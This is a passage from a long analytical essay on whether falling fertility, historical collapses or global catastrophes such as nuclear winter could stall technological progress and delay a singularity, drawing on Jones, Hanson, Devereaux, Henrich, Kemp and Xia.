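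Births have since fallen faster than the UN projected. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) puts world fertility at 2.2 births per woman in 2025, down from 2.6 in 2007, and China's population at 9.6 million below the UN's 2024 forecast. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who found that 37 countries had recorded 9.3 percent fewer births than the UN projected. They argue that a stable world population needs about 2.2 births per woman, rather than the usual 2.1, because more children die in poor countries. They estimate that world fertility is probably already below replacement and that population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

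That is close to the UN's low-fertility scenario, in which population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, doubts that the UN will lower its central projection that far.

Even in the low scenario, population falls more slowly than in Jones's example, dropping from 8.9 to 7.0 billion over 47 years, or about half a percent a year. At that rate, under his formulas, income can reach 1.9 to 2.5 times today's level if ideas get harder to find, and 7.4 times if they don't. For population to fall by 1 percent a year, world fertility would have to settle at about 1.55 births per woman, assuming 30 years between generations. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider such levels quite possible. In their conclusion, which Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, they guess that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin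 America and perhaps 1.5 in Northern Europe, and that only very religious societies will sustain 1.8. An annual decline of 1 percent is therefore plausible in the twenty-second century but unlikely to be the average for this one.

### Hanson's budget of remaining innovation

Robin Hanson reaches a similar result with a shorter argument in Overcoming Bias' *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. He treats innovation as a by-product of economic activity, so all innovation to date is proportional to everything the world has ever produced. When the economy grows at a steady rate, each year's output is the same fraction of that total, so technology improves by the same percentage each year. When the economy shrinks, each year adds less to a larger total, so the percentage falls towards zero.

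On Overcoming Bias he then worked out how much innovation is left before the pause. Suppose the world economy doubles every D years until it peaks and from then on halves every H years, forever. Set output at the peak to 1 a year. Although the decline never ends, its total output is finite:

H / ln 2

If the economy had instead kept growing, its total output over the next T years would have been

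D × (2^(T/D) − 1) / ln 2

Setting the two equal gives 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, and therefore

T = D log₂(1 + H/D)

T is the number of years of ordinary growth that would bring as much innovation as the entire decline. Hanson uses a doubling time of 23.9 years, the average since 1980, and assumes that the peak is 30 years away. He takes the fall in population as a stand-in for the fall in output, which gives three cases:

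| Births per woman, according to Hanson | Years for population to halve | Years' worth of innovation after the peak | Total, including the 30 years before it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 | 43 | 73 |
| 1.68 | 120 | 62 | 92 |

The last row contains an error. With replacement at 2.1, a fertility of 1.68 halves the population in about 93 years, not 120, which brings the total to 85 years' worth. The date of the population peak affects the total more. Hanson assumes the peak is 30 years away, which matches Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's projection. If it is 60 years away, as in the UN's central projection, his middle case rises from 73 years' worth to 103.

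Output might also keep growing for a while after population peaks, because income per person would still be rising. Hanson grants this but thinks output would eventually fall faster than population, since many modern methods have high fixed costs that pay off only at large scale, and a shrinking economy would have to abandon some of them. He doubts that such refinements could change the answer much and expects no more than a century's worth of further innovation.

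Hanson's formula implies a limit on total innovation after the peak, although a reader correctly objected that in any given year innovation would only slow down, since people would still be around to innovate. The total approaches that limit very slowly. In Hanson's middle case, the first 20 years' worth of innovation after the peak takes about 33 years, the first 30 years' worth takes 70, and the first 40 takes nearly 180. A discovery that would have needed 44 years of ordinary progress after the peak never comes unless the decline ends.

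The delay to a singularity therefore depends heavily on how much research remains. If a shrinking population can still do enough research to develop the missing technology, the decline delays it by a few decades, or at worst by a century or two. If the technology requires slightly more research than that, the world must wait for population to recover.

### Why the pause could last centuries

In Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson predicts that population will fall for several centuries and then rise again as insular, high-fertility groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews multiply. He compares them to the Christians who came to dominate a declining Roman Empire. Groups that resist new technology usually fall behind neighbours who adopt it. During an innovation pause there would be little new technology to resist, so these groups could keep their customs without falling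 behind.

Fast-growing groups such as the Amish would take centuries to reach eight billion people because they start from so few. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their number has doubled roughly every 20 years. At that rate, the 20,000-fold increase to eight billion would take 14.3 doublings, or about 290 years. If they doubled only every 30 years, it would take about 430 years. If all such groups together started with four million people and doubled every 20 years, it would take about 220 years.

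Suppose, as a rough calculation, that 9 billion people in 2055 halve in number every 60 years, while a separate Amish population continues to double every 20. World population would bottom out around 2225 at about 1.7 billion, roughly its level in the early twentieth century, and a quarter of those people would be Amish. The total would return to 8 billion shortly before 2310, after nearly 250 years below that level.

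Innovation might take even longer to recover. Hanson argues that it would not regain its old pace until the economy was as large as before the fall, and perhaps not even then if people had lost the habit of innovating. In Jones's model, ideas would also be harder to find than they are today, so a world that regained its old population would still innovate more slowly than ours.

The population's low point also weakens the case for a complete halt to innovation. With 1.7 billion people, most of them still outside the insular groups, the world would have about as many inhabitants as it did when people developed the aeroplane and quantum mechanics. Research problems would be much harder than they were then, but a larger share of people could be scientists.

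### Unused talent

Raising the share of people who do research would help less if it had to offset the growing difficulty of research as well as the loss of people. American research effort rose 23-fold while the country's population less than tripled, so most of the rise came from devoting more of the economy to research. The rest of the world has far more room for such a rise, because billions of people have never had a realistic chance to become scientists.

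Recruiting unused talent into research could postpone a pause in innovation considerably, but only until that talent is used up. If population halves every 60 years, a tenfold rise in the share of people who do research would keep the number of researchers above today's level for about 200 years. But if research effort has to double every 13 years to sustain growth, as it has in the United States, the same rise would be enough for only 43 years, even with a constant population.

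Much of this reserve will be in Africa. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, whose forecast BioEdge reports, expects sub-Saharan Africa's share of the world's births to rise from 29 percent in 2021 to 54 percent in 2100. Hanson thinks this shift will hurt innovation because he expects less of it from the region. He is judging by present conditions, which better schools and universities could change. China, for example, produced only a small share of the world's research two generations ago.

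### Whether fertility will recover

Hanson's pause would never begin if fertility rose again before population had fallen far. Jones's formulas take the decline as given, so they don't rule this out, but the recent evidence is discouraging. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted fertility trends to 236 countries. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), 219 of the country-specific trends point downwards and none is levelling off. They expect only a small rebound, as women who postponed having children have them.

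Financial incentives have done little to raise birth rates so far. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, but Aris reports that its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 children per woman in 2025. South Korea's rate has risen two years in a row but is still only around 0.8.

Hanson thinks that large enough payments to parents would raise fertility, and that governments could borrow the money at no real cost because the extra children would later pay taxes. He doubts that governments will do it, since a significant rise in fertility might mean earlier marriage, shorter schooling and less intensive parenting, which today's elites would resist. His wider theory of cultural decay makes him more pessimistic than the fertility figures alone would. But three hundred years is a long time for every large country to fail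 to raise fertility when each has a strong reason to try, and if one succeeded, the others could copy its policy.

In a version of his model where people choose how many children to have, Jones found that a society that lets its population shrink for long enough can reach a point where even the best policy no longer restores growth. If it adopts the same policy earlier, its population grows and incomes keep rising. This is only one model, but it suggests that a recovery of fertility in 2060 would be worth far more than the same recovery in 2200.

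### Whether high-fertility groups will stay the same

The other way out of the pause depends on the Amish and similar groups keeping their customs while they multiply 20,000-fold. Readers of Overcoming Bias doubted this. One pointed out that Amish growth has slowed since 2012, possibly because of family planning. Another argued that in a world without innovators, anyone who left the community to become one would make a fortune, so many would leave. A third reader, a Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jew, wrote that his society is fairly supportive of innovation and is joining the wider economy.

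Some of these objections imply a shorter delay and others a longer one. If the groups come to accept new technology and still have large families, innovation resumes well before 2300. If they accept it but also start having smaller families, like everyone else, the population keeps declining until some other group starts to grow. The 290-year figure therefore only illustrates how long exponential growth from a small base takes.

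There is also some reason to expect a new high-fertility group to replace any that assimilates. Any culture or belief that leads people to have many children will become more common with each generation if they pass it on. Jones mentions this possibility in a review of earlier work, citing the ultra-Orthodox in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. He leaves it out of his models, which is one reason they end with an empty planet.

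### Whether a smaller world could keep its industry

Both Jones and Hanson assume that a shrinking society can at least keep the technology it has. Another of Hanson's readers argued that a society can't stagnate in this way, because supply chains are so complex and change so often that keeping factories running takes constant problem-solving by a great many engineers. A society that still had those engineers would go on inventing things, and one without them would collapse. Someone replied that the ingenuity needed to keep a system running may add nothing to what the system can do. For example, a team that redesigns a machine because a supplier has closed is innovating, but the new machine is no better than the old one.

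Hanson's own account partly supports the pessimistic view. He expects people in a shrinking economy to patch complex systems at growing cost instead of replacing them, and to abandon some entirely. A chip factory, for example, needs a huge market to pay for its equipment, so a world with a fifth of today's customers might have to use older, simpler chips. That would set back a singularity more than a pause that left technology intact, because computing is the technology a singularity most needs.

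How far this would go is unclear. In the 1920s, the world ran a large industrial economy with under 2 billion people, but its products were much simpler and its population was young and growing. A society that shrinks to the same size will have an older workforce and far more retired people to support, but it will also have written knowledge and machines that the 1920s lacked.

### Later views on AI

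This argument applies only if machines don't replace the missing researchers first, and MacAskill has changed his mind about that. A few years after his book, he told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by at least a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. He had previously reasoned that the last century's steady progress would probably continue. He came to put more trust in detailed arguments about particular technologies after seeing that kind of reasoning better predict the coronavirus pandemic, solar power and AI. He acknowledged that forecasters with strong general track records did not share his new view. On his new timeline, AI would arrive decades before population peaks, which would make stagnation much less likely than the 35 percent chance he gave in his book.

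Hanson was much more doubtful when he wrote his posts on the innovation pause. He called human-level AI before the pause an "off chance" and thought it would be quite a challenge even with 60 to 90 years. Policies that slow AI down would make it harder still.

Hanson's position in 2026 is less clear. After he criticised proposals to pause AI in *This Time Is Always Different*, a reader commented on Overcoming Bias that this was the second recent post in which he seemed to have changed his mind about human-level and superhuman AI, which he had formerly thought decades if not centuries away. A reply, apparently from Hanson though this is unconfirmed, said "I said nothing about timescales here." Someone can oppose a pause without believing that human-level AI is near, so the post is weak evidence that he now expects it to arrive before the population falls.

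## What past collapses and stagnations did to technology

Several past societies lost technologies, which is some evidence about whether a shrinking or failing civilization could keep its own. People may forget how to do something, or they may remember but no longer have the customers, materials or safety that made it worth doing. An abandoned technique can return as soon as conditions improve, but someone has to reinvent a forgotten one or learn it from foreigners.

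### The script that disappeared with the palaces

Around 1200 BC the palaces of Mycenaean Greece burned down, and so did many cities further east. The collapse of the network of Bronze Age states they belonged to took decades, and *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) gives 1177 BC as a rough date for it.

Palace officials had written Greek in Linear B, a script with about 90 signs for syllables and many more for goods such as sheep, wool and oil. They used it almost entirely for accounts, and probably only a few dozen people at each palace knew it. Once the palaces were gone, nobody needed the accounts or trained new scribes, and the script died out. Greeks did not write again until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet, about 400 years later.

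The archaeologist Anthony Snodgrass counted about 320 known Greek sites from the thirteenth century BC, 130 from the twelfth and 40 from the eleventh. Archaeologists have since found more sites from the later centuries, so the true decline was smaller, but still large. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, Morris (2022) estimated energy capture per person in the societies that captured the most, and found that it fell between 1200 and 1000 BC.

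Egyptians and Phoenicians went on writing after the Greeks stopped, and Cyprus kept a syllabic script related to the lost Greek one. The Greeks therefore could borrow an alphabet instead of reinventing writing. It was better than their old script because a potter or trader could learn its two dozen letters without years of training. By then the Greeks had also learned to make iron tools.

South Asia had a longer gap in writing. The Indus cities stopped using their script around 1900 BC, and the region's next securely dated writing is from about the third century BC. Scholars still dispute whether the Indus signs recorded a language.

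### What fell in the Roman West

The western Roman Empire left much better evidence, because archaeologists can count its rubbish. One group of potteries at La Graufesenque in southern France sold tableware as far away as Scotland and Libya, and ordinary households could afford some of the empire's imported pottery. In ACOUP's *Rome*, the historian Bret Devereaux describes how this economy broke down. In most of the West, the number of rural sites that archaeologists can detect fell, often by half or more, and by three quarters in one survey near Rome. Animal bones, which indicate how much meat people ate, almost vanish from Italian deposits by 650. The average cow shrank from 120 centimetres tall to 112, smaller than before the Romans came.

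Some of the apparent decline in sites is an illusion, because a wooden hut with a thatched roof leaves less behind than a villa with stone walls and roof tiles. Devereaux thinks the decline is too large and consistent for this to explain all of it. The switch to wood and thatch is also some evidence of decline, because it means people had stopped using durable materials.

He thinks farms produced less because regions stopped specializing, not because farming methods got worse. Under the empire, safe seas and a common currency had let regions specialize, so southern Spain could concentrate on olive oil. Without reliable markets, farmers went back to growing a little of everything. This protected families against a bad harvest but produced less on average, so the same land and tools fed fewer people.

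A few techniques did disappear locally. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins writes in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that potters in Britain stopped using the wheel in the early fifth century and did not take it up again for almost 300 years. Potters elsewhere in the former empire kept using it.

The best continuous measure of Roman industry is the lead in Greenland's ice. Smelting silver ore released lead into the air, and some of it settled there. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) measured lead in an ice core about 12 times for each year of the Roman era and dated the layers to within a year or two. Emissions in the first two centuries AD were nearly four times as high as in the last decades of the Roman Republic. They fell sharply when the Antonine plague struck in 165,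 reached their lowest point during the civil wars and pandemic of the third century, and stayed low until about 750.

Little of this decline came from lost knowledge. It began three centuries before the last western emperor was deposed, when Roman engineers were as capable as ever. Plague had killed miners and customers, and the state later cut the silver in the denarius to under 4 percent. Delile, Dendievel and colleagues (2026), in *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives*, used chemical fingerprints to trace the lead in 19 European peat bogs to its sources. Broadly the same mining regions supplied it before and after the decline, and mining continued on a smaller scale, so people evidently still knew how to smelt the ores.

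How long the West took to recover depends on the measure. The table below combines lead dates from Delile and colleagues with those from *Pervasive Arctic lead pollution suggests substantial growth in medieval silver production* (McConnell, Chellman and colleagues, 2019). The population dates come from a chart by the historian Bruce Frier that ACOUP reproduces, and the energy figures come from Morris.

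| Measure | Decline | Return to the Roman level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead pollution in Greenland ice | By about two thirds | For 45 years in the late eighth century, then around 1200 |
| Population of Italy, Gaul, Spain and the Danube region | Steep, but hard to measure | Between 1100 and 1250 |
| Energy per person in the leading society anywhere | From 100 to 600 | About 1100, in China |
| Wheel-made pottery in Britain | To nothing | After almost 300 years |
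| Widest dome in Europe | From 43 metres to just over 30 for new ones | 1436, in Florence |

New mining under Charlemagne's dynasty caused the eighth-century peak in lead pollution, which fell sharply again soon after Charlemagne's death. Population took so long to recover partly because western Europe had settled into a poorer way of farming that could not feed more people. Devereaux stresses that the decline could have lasted for centuries without being especially deep. Population recovered even later in the eastern provinces, around 1850 in Egypt, but those provinces had started from a much higher density.

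### The Black Death

The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, but it did not set European technology back a long way. This suggests that population alone does not determine how much technology a society can keep.

Industrial output certainly fell. McConnell and colleagues found that lead pollution recorded in 13 Arctic ice cores dropped by half or more, nearly as much as in the Roman decline. But the aftermath was different. By the late 1450s miners had developed better ways to drain deep shafts, so they could reopen flooded mines that everyone had considered exhausted. Europeans began printing with movable type at about the same time, while the population was still below its earlier peak.

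The plague's survivors also became richer. ACOUP explains that farmers gave up the worst land, so each remaining farmer produced more, and workers could demand higher wages because there were fewer of them. The plague left Europe's towns, courts, monasteries and trade routes in place. After Rome fell, by contrast, income per person declined along with population, because the collapse destroyed much of the system that had made workers productive.

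The Antonine plague complicates this explanation, because the western empire lasted another three centuries and lead output still did not recover. McConnell and colleagues suggest that Roman society had little resilience. Another possibility is bad luck, since a second great plague and 50 years of civil war followed within a century.

### Song China's iron and the stall after it

Song China (960–1279) probably had the most advanced economy in the world. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated in the 1960s that it produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, about six times as much as in 806. That is a little over a kilogram per person for a population of about 100 million. Hartwell worked largely from tax records, which his critic Donald Wagner considers too inconsistent to support such an exact total, although Wagner accepts that the industry grew a great deal.

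In 1127 Jurchen invaders from the north-east captured the Song capital, Kaifeng, the main market for northern iron. The foundries that supplied it declined. The Mongols conquered the rest of the country by 1279. Historians have no reliable figures for iron output after the fall of Kaifeng, so they don't know exactly how far it fell or when it recovered.

The invaders also took away a water-driven astronomical clock tower, about 12 metres high, that the official Su Song had built in Kaifeng. The court that fled south tried to build another. Su Song had written an illustrated book about the machine, but the attempt failed, apparently because the original builders had known things they never wrote down.

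Most Song technology survived both conquests. Chinese workers went on casting iron, printing books and making gunpowder. Over the following centuries, harvests grew and the population eventually reached about 400 million, but the rapid advance of the eleventh century did not resume. China gained few fundamentally new machines before steam engines and modern steelmaking arrived from abroad in the nineteenth century. Of the cases here, this period of some 600 or 700 years comes closest to a long stagnation without a collapse.

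### The tools missing from Tasmania

Tasmania, one of the regions in Kremer's test that rising seas had isolated, may be the clearest case of a population forgetting skills. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 people had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. Their ancestors had used bone points and eaten a lot of fish. Excavations show that both practices disappeared between roughly 4,000 and 3,500 years ago and never returned.

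The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a mechanism in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Suppose that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than their model by luck or talent, and a larger population has more of these lucky learners. In Henrich's model the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

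Here N is the number of people who learn from one another, α is how far a typical learner falls short, and β is how much learners vary. Skill holds steady only if N is at least e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is 7 times β, about 600 people are enough. If α is 9 times β, it takes about 4,500, so an island of 4,000 would slowly lose a skill that an island of 5,000 would keep.

Critics doubt that the Tasmanians forgot anything they still wanted. Fish is a lean food, and people who could hunt seals may have done better without it. Tasmanians may have used bone points to sew fitted clothes, which fur cloaks and greased skin could replace. Some mainland tools that Tasmanians lacked were invented after the seas rose, so they had never had them. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers' toolkits vary with the risks of their environment, not with population. But Michelle Kline and Robert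 Boyd (2010) compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones.

The archaeological evidence from Tasmania can't show whether people forgot how to make certain tools or chose to stop making them, because the tools disappear from the record in both cases. If Henrich is right, the mechanism is directly relevant to a world with a falling population, since the number of people needed to maintain a technique rises steeply with its difficulty. When α is 20 times β, that number is about 270 million. But his formula leaves out writing, schools and machines that do the skilled part of the work, all of which make a technique easier to pass on.

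### How long states last

Researchers have measured how long states survive to get a more systematic record than a few famous cases provide. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. He studied 41 empires from before about 600 AD, which lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *the fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. A constant risk with that average is 1/220, or about 0.45 percent, a year. An empire would then have a 37 percent chance of ending within the next century, whatever its age.

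Marten Scheffer, Luke Kemp and colleagues got a different result with 324 premodern states. *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (Washington State University, 2023) explains that they used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to measure how the risk of death changes with age. A state's risk of collapse rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off. *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) reports the same pattern in a second database of 291 polities.

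Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, agreed with Arbesman. His 168 empires lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210, and a constant risk of ending fitted their lifespans well. His statistical test was somewhat too lenient, because he estimated the average from the same data he tested. The low risk that Scheffer and colleagues found for young states could also be partly due to missing records, since a kingdom that lasted ten years is less likely to appear in a historical atlas. The studies' findings differ mainly on young states and agree that very old ones do not become steadily more fragile.

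None of these rates measures how often civilizations lose technology. Kemp warns that an "end" in his dataset can be a full collapse, a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, or a change of government such as Rome's from republic to empire. Rome's change came just before the greatest boom in lead and silver production in the ancient world, and production later plunged while the empire still stood. The fate of the Roman state would therefore have been a poor guide to its industry.

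The dates also depend heavily on definitions. In Arbesman's data, Rome lasts 400 years and Byzantium is a separate empire. Ciliberti's data treat the two as a single empire that lasted over a millennium, but count every Chinese dynasty separately. Using 0.45 percent a year as the hazard rate of a technological collapse would include many events in which farmers, smiths and scribes carried on much as before under a new ruler.

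### Falling returns to complexity

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter offers the best-known general theory of collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, soldiers, roads and colonies. The easiest and most useful additions come first, so each later one takes more resources and achieves less. Eventually a society needs so much to maintain itself that it has no reserves left for a bad harvest or an invasion, and many of its members would be better off without it. Tainter applies the same reasoning to research, and economists now find that each new idea takes more researchers than the last.

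Rome's last centuries fit the first part of this theory well. Conquest had once paid for itself, but later emperors had to defend long frontiers without new plunder. They debased the coinage, and ACOUP describes the administration that Diocletian and Constantine built in response as top-heavy and probably a drag on the economy. The theory explains what came next less well. If Roman complexity had become a net burden, peasants should have eaten better once the tax collectors had gone, but ACOUP cites evidence that they had less meat, smaller cattle and fewer goods. The eastern half of the empire was also at least as complex as the western, and it lasted much longer.

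The other cases give the theory little support. Mycenaean palaces may have come to need more resources than their economies could sustain, but the surviving tablets don't show returns falling over time. Song China was still growing when invaders took its capital, and Tasmania had no officials or armies that could have become a burden.

### Cultures that decay

Robin Hanson's *Civs Rot*, on Overcoming Bias, attributes the decline of civilizations to cultural decay. He describes regions as poor, divided and stable both before a civilization rises and after it falls. An impressive civilization is rich, unified and rising, but it later begins to decline while still rich and unified. Since wealth and unity haven't changed yet, Hanson infers that something else must have turned growth into decline, and he calls this "culture". He thinks cultures occasionally become unusually good by luck and then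 drift back towards the average, as corporate cultures do. In his view, high wealth and large scale speed up this decay by leaving fewer rival cultures to compete, and poverty and division eventually reverse it.

Part of this pattern follows from how Hanson chose his cases. If growth depends partly on luck, a period chosen for its exceptional growth will usually be followed by a less exceptional one, even if the culture stays the same. Hanson admits that choosing an impressive period guarantees that earlier times will look worse, but he wrongly denies that it affects how later times compare. A commenter on his post added that systems can boom and crash without any change in their underlying rules. In the standard model of foxes and rabbits, for example, the foxes multiply until they run short of rabbits and then die off, even though neither species has changed.

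Rome roughly fits Hanson's order of events, in which growth fails before wealth and unity, because mining fell long before the empire broke up. But a plague is a simpler explanation for that fall than cultural decay. Ciliberti also found that empires lasting less than three centuries, which were the majority since the median lifespan was 210 years, typically stayed near their maximum size until they ended. Territory is only a rough guide to growth, so this doesn't refute Hanson, but dominant empires apparently didn't usually go through a long decline.

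Tasmania is hard to reconcile with the idea that small scale lets a culture recover, since its people were few and poor for thousands of years and their toolkit shrank. Hanson could answer that recovery requires competition among many separate cultures, which one isolated island could not provide. That answer would fit his view that a single world culture is even more worrying than a large empire.

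### Institutions that stop adapting

In *How Progress Ends* (2025), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey blames stagnation on institutions. He argues that progress needs both decentralized exploration, in which many people try different things without asking permission, and organizations strong enough to spread what works. The right balance changes as technology changes. A bureaucracy that is excellent at catching up or scaling up a known method can stifle the next invention, and the people who run it usually have good reasons to resist reform. Frey therefore considers stagnation the normal result when nobody reforms institutions in time.

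This explains China after the Song better than the other two theories do. Song merchants traded widely overseas, but the first Ming emperor banned private sea trade in the fourteenth century. The state later gave up its own great voyages too. The examination system drew talented men into office and away from workshops. An invasion broke the northern iron industry, but a single invasion can't explain why rapid advance didn't resume for centuries after order returned.

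The Black Death is a useful comparison because it hit regions with different institutions. English landlords tried to freeze wages by law in 1351 but largely failed, and serfdom faded. In much of eastern Europe, landlords eventually tied peasants more firmly to the land, and those regions fell behind. Rome in the fourth century looks more like eastern Europe because, according to ACOUP, Constantine restricted workers' movement to make taxes easier to collect.

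Frey's theory is easiest to apply in hindsight. Once we know that a country stagnated, we can nearly always find an institution that failed to adapt, so a test of the theory would have to identify such institutions before the stagnation began. The theory also explains little about the burned palaces of Greece, where the institution that sustained the use of writing ceased to exist.

### Whether ordinary people were better off

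A collapse in which a society lost its writing or trade could still improve life for most of its members. Kemp has argued this at length, most recently in a book on more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, which Carrington (2025) describes in *‘Self-termination is most likely’*. He and his co-authors point out that many premodern states were predatory. By one calculation that Resilience quotes, inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three quarters of the way to the theoretical maximum, at which one person would own everything beyond bare subsistence. When such a state fell, most people no longer had to pay its taxes.

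The evidence on Rome is divided. The bones, buildings and pottery that Devereaux collects suggest that peasants as well as aristocrats became poorer, but human skeletons may support Kemp. Devereaux first reported that people became shorter in the fifth century, then added a note to ACOUP about a larger study from 2019, which found that people were shorter when the empire was populous and grew taller as the population fell. The study attributes this to disease, which spreads more easily in crowded and connected places. Devereaux suspects that burial customs distort the sample, because wealthy Romans often cremated their dead and so left no skeletons to measure.

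Both could be right, since someone can own fewer pots and also catch fewer infections. Neither finding includes the people who died in the decline, or the children who were never born because their parents could not feed them. Kemp's argument also matters for the date of a singularity, because if most survivors prefer life without the old state, they have less reason to rebuild the cities and trade that the state's advanced technology depended on, and recovery could take longer.

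### Whether anyone was left to carry on

Bostrom's observation that every known collapse was local fits all of these cases. Phoenicians kept writing when Greeks stopped, Constantinople remained a great city for centuries after Rome had shrunk, and Chinese inventions such as printing and gunpowder continued to develop elsewhere. *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* found that the history of atmospheric lead pollution differs greatly between regions, as one would expect if mining booms and busts were regional.

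But local collapses still harmed the world as a whole, because the societies that survived did not always keep the leading edge of the economy moving. Morris's series follows whichever society captured the most energy per person. It fell for five centuries and took another five to recover. It would hardly have fallen if another society had promptly taken Rome's place, but China could not do so at first because the Han Empire had broken up in the third century. Useful knowledge kept accumulating in that time, for example in Indian mathematics and Chinese metallurgy, so research was set back by less than a thousand years.

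Bostrom himself raises the usual reply to his argument, that globalization may have removed the outsiders. If every advanced economy depends on the same suppliers, banks and shipping routes, a failure in one could bring down all of them. Resilience cites the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the coronavirus pandemic as shocks that spread through such connections, though neither came close to destroying any technology.

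Earlier disasters in connected regions give some idea of how a global collapse might go. The Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean traded copper and tin over long distances, and many fell within a few decades of one another, but Egypt and the Phoenician ports kept their writing. The Black Death spread along trade routes across much of Eurasia, yet people kept their technology nearly everywhere it went. Connections also protect knowledge by spreading copies of it, a protection that isolated Tasmania lacked. A textbook held in thousands of libraries is much harder to lose than a script known to a few dozen scribes, which can disappear in one bad decade.

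Rome is the more worrying precedent because its trade links had changed how people produced things. Bronze Age farmers could grow the same barley without the palace. Many Roman farmers and potters produced for distant markets, and when those markets failed, living standards in some places fell below pre-Roman levels. Modern industry is much more specialized. Losing a few of the firms that supply chipmaking machines might leave the world unable to make computer chips, even if every textbook survived.

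The historical sample is too small to show how likely such a failure is. Famous collapses are also a biased selection, because writers favor dramatic cases and write less about societies that got through a crisis. Large datasets do not fully solve this. Kemp had to leave out the Maya, the Indus cities, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui, some of the most discussed cases, because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain.

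We could learn little about the risk of a global collapse even from a perfect record of local ones. Suppose states have existed for 5,000 years without a global collapse. A constant risk of 0.06 percent a year, or about 6 percent a century, would still produce a run that long about one time in twenty, so a much higher risk looks unlikely. But for most of that time no single failure could have reached every advanced society. If we count only the past 200 years, when steamships, telegraphs and later trade connected the continents, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.5 percent a year, or 78 percent a century. The past two centuries are therefore compatible with a negligible risk of global collapse, but also with a risk high enough to make one likely within a lifetime or two.

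## What could bring down a global industrial civilization

The historical record puts only loose limits on the risk of a global collapse, so any estimate has to start from the ways one could happen. To cause one, a shock would have to stop production in every advanced region for long enough that people lost the equipment and skills to restart it. Researchers have studied how many people each kind of disaster might kill far more than whether the survivors could keep their industry.

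### Nuclear war and the soot it would produce

A nuclear war could ruin countries that no bomb hit. Burning cities produce soot, and a hot enough fire could carry it into the stratosphere, above the rain that washes smoke out of the lower air within days or weeks. There it would block sunlight for years. Crops would fail in the cold, exporting countries would keep their food at home, and people far from the fighting would starve.

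In 2022 a team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia put numbers on this chain. They took six possible wars, simulated the weather after each one, and fed the results into models of crops and fisheries. Three of the six are enough to show the range:

| War | Warheads | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | Largest fall in crop calories | People without food after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
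| India and Pakistan, small | 100 | 5 | 27 million | about 7% | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, large | 500 | 47 | 164 million | about 50% | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | about 90% | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the world's cropland cools by almost 15°C within two years. The 5.3 billion people without food make up four fifths of the population of the countries studied.

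The death tolls depend on how people respond as well as on the weather. Xia's team assumed that international food trade stops, that stored food runs out in the first year, and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops. The team calculated that even with normal harvests, a halt in trade would leave about 350 million people without food, because countries could feed only 94.8 percent of the world's population. The total for the small war is lower because the team assumed that people would then eat half of the grain that now goes to animals. If countries instead shared all food equally, wasted none and fed no grain to animals, harvests after the large war between India and Pakistan would still feed everyone, but harvests after the largest war would not.

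The main scientific dispute is over how high the soot would rise. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the small war and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the climate hardly changed. Xia's co-author Alan Robock and several colleagues replied that Reisner's team had simulated an area with too little fuel for a firestorm.

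The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, lists fires and their emissions among the most uncertain steps between a nuclear war and its environmental effects. Nobody has good data on how much of a modern city would burn. Building materials have changed since the firestorms of the Second World War, and a blast can blow out flames or leave rubble that smoulders. The committee did no modelling of its own, so it did not settle who is right.

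Forest fires provide some evidence that smoke can rise so far. Smoke from large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it so that it rose higher, and it stayed there for months. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the small war in the table, and they burned trees instead of cities.

Newer studies of the consequences often take the amount of soot as given. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reuses the 5- and 150-million-tonne cases, with an updated simulation of the smaller one. It adds the sunburn and skin cancer caused by the extra ultraviolet light that a damaged ozone layer would let through. But if Reisner is right about the soot, most of this harm would disappear along with the cold.

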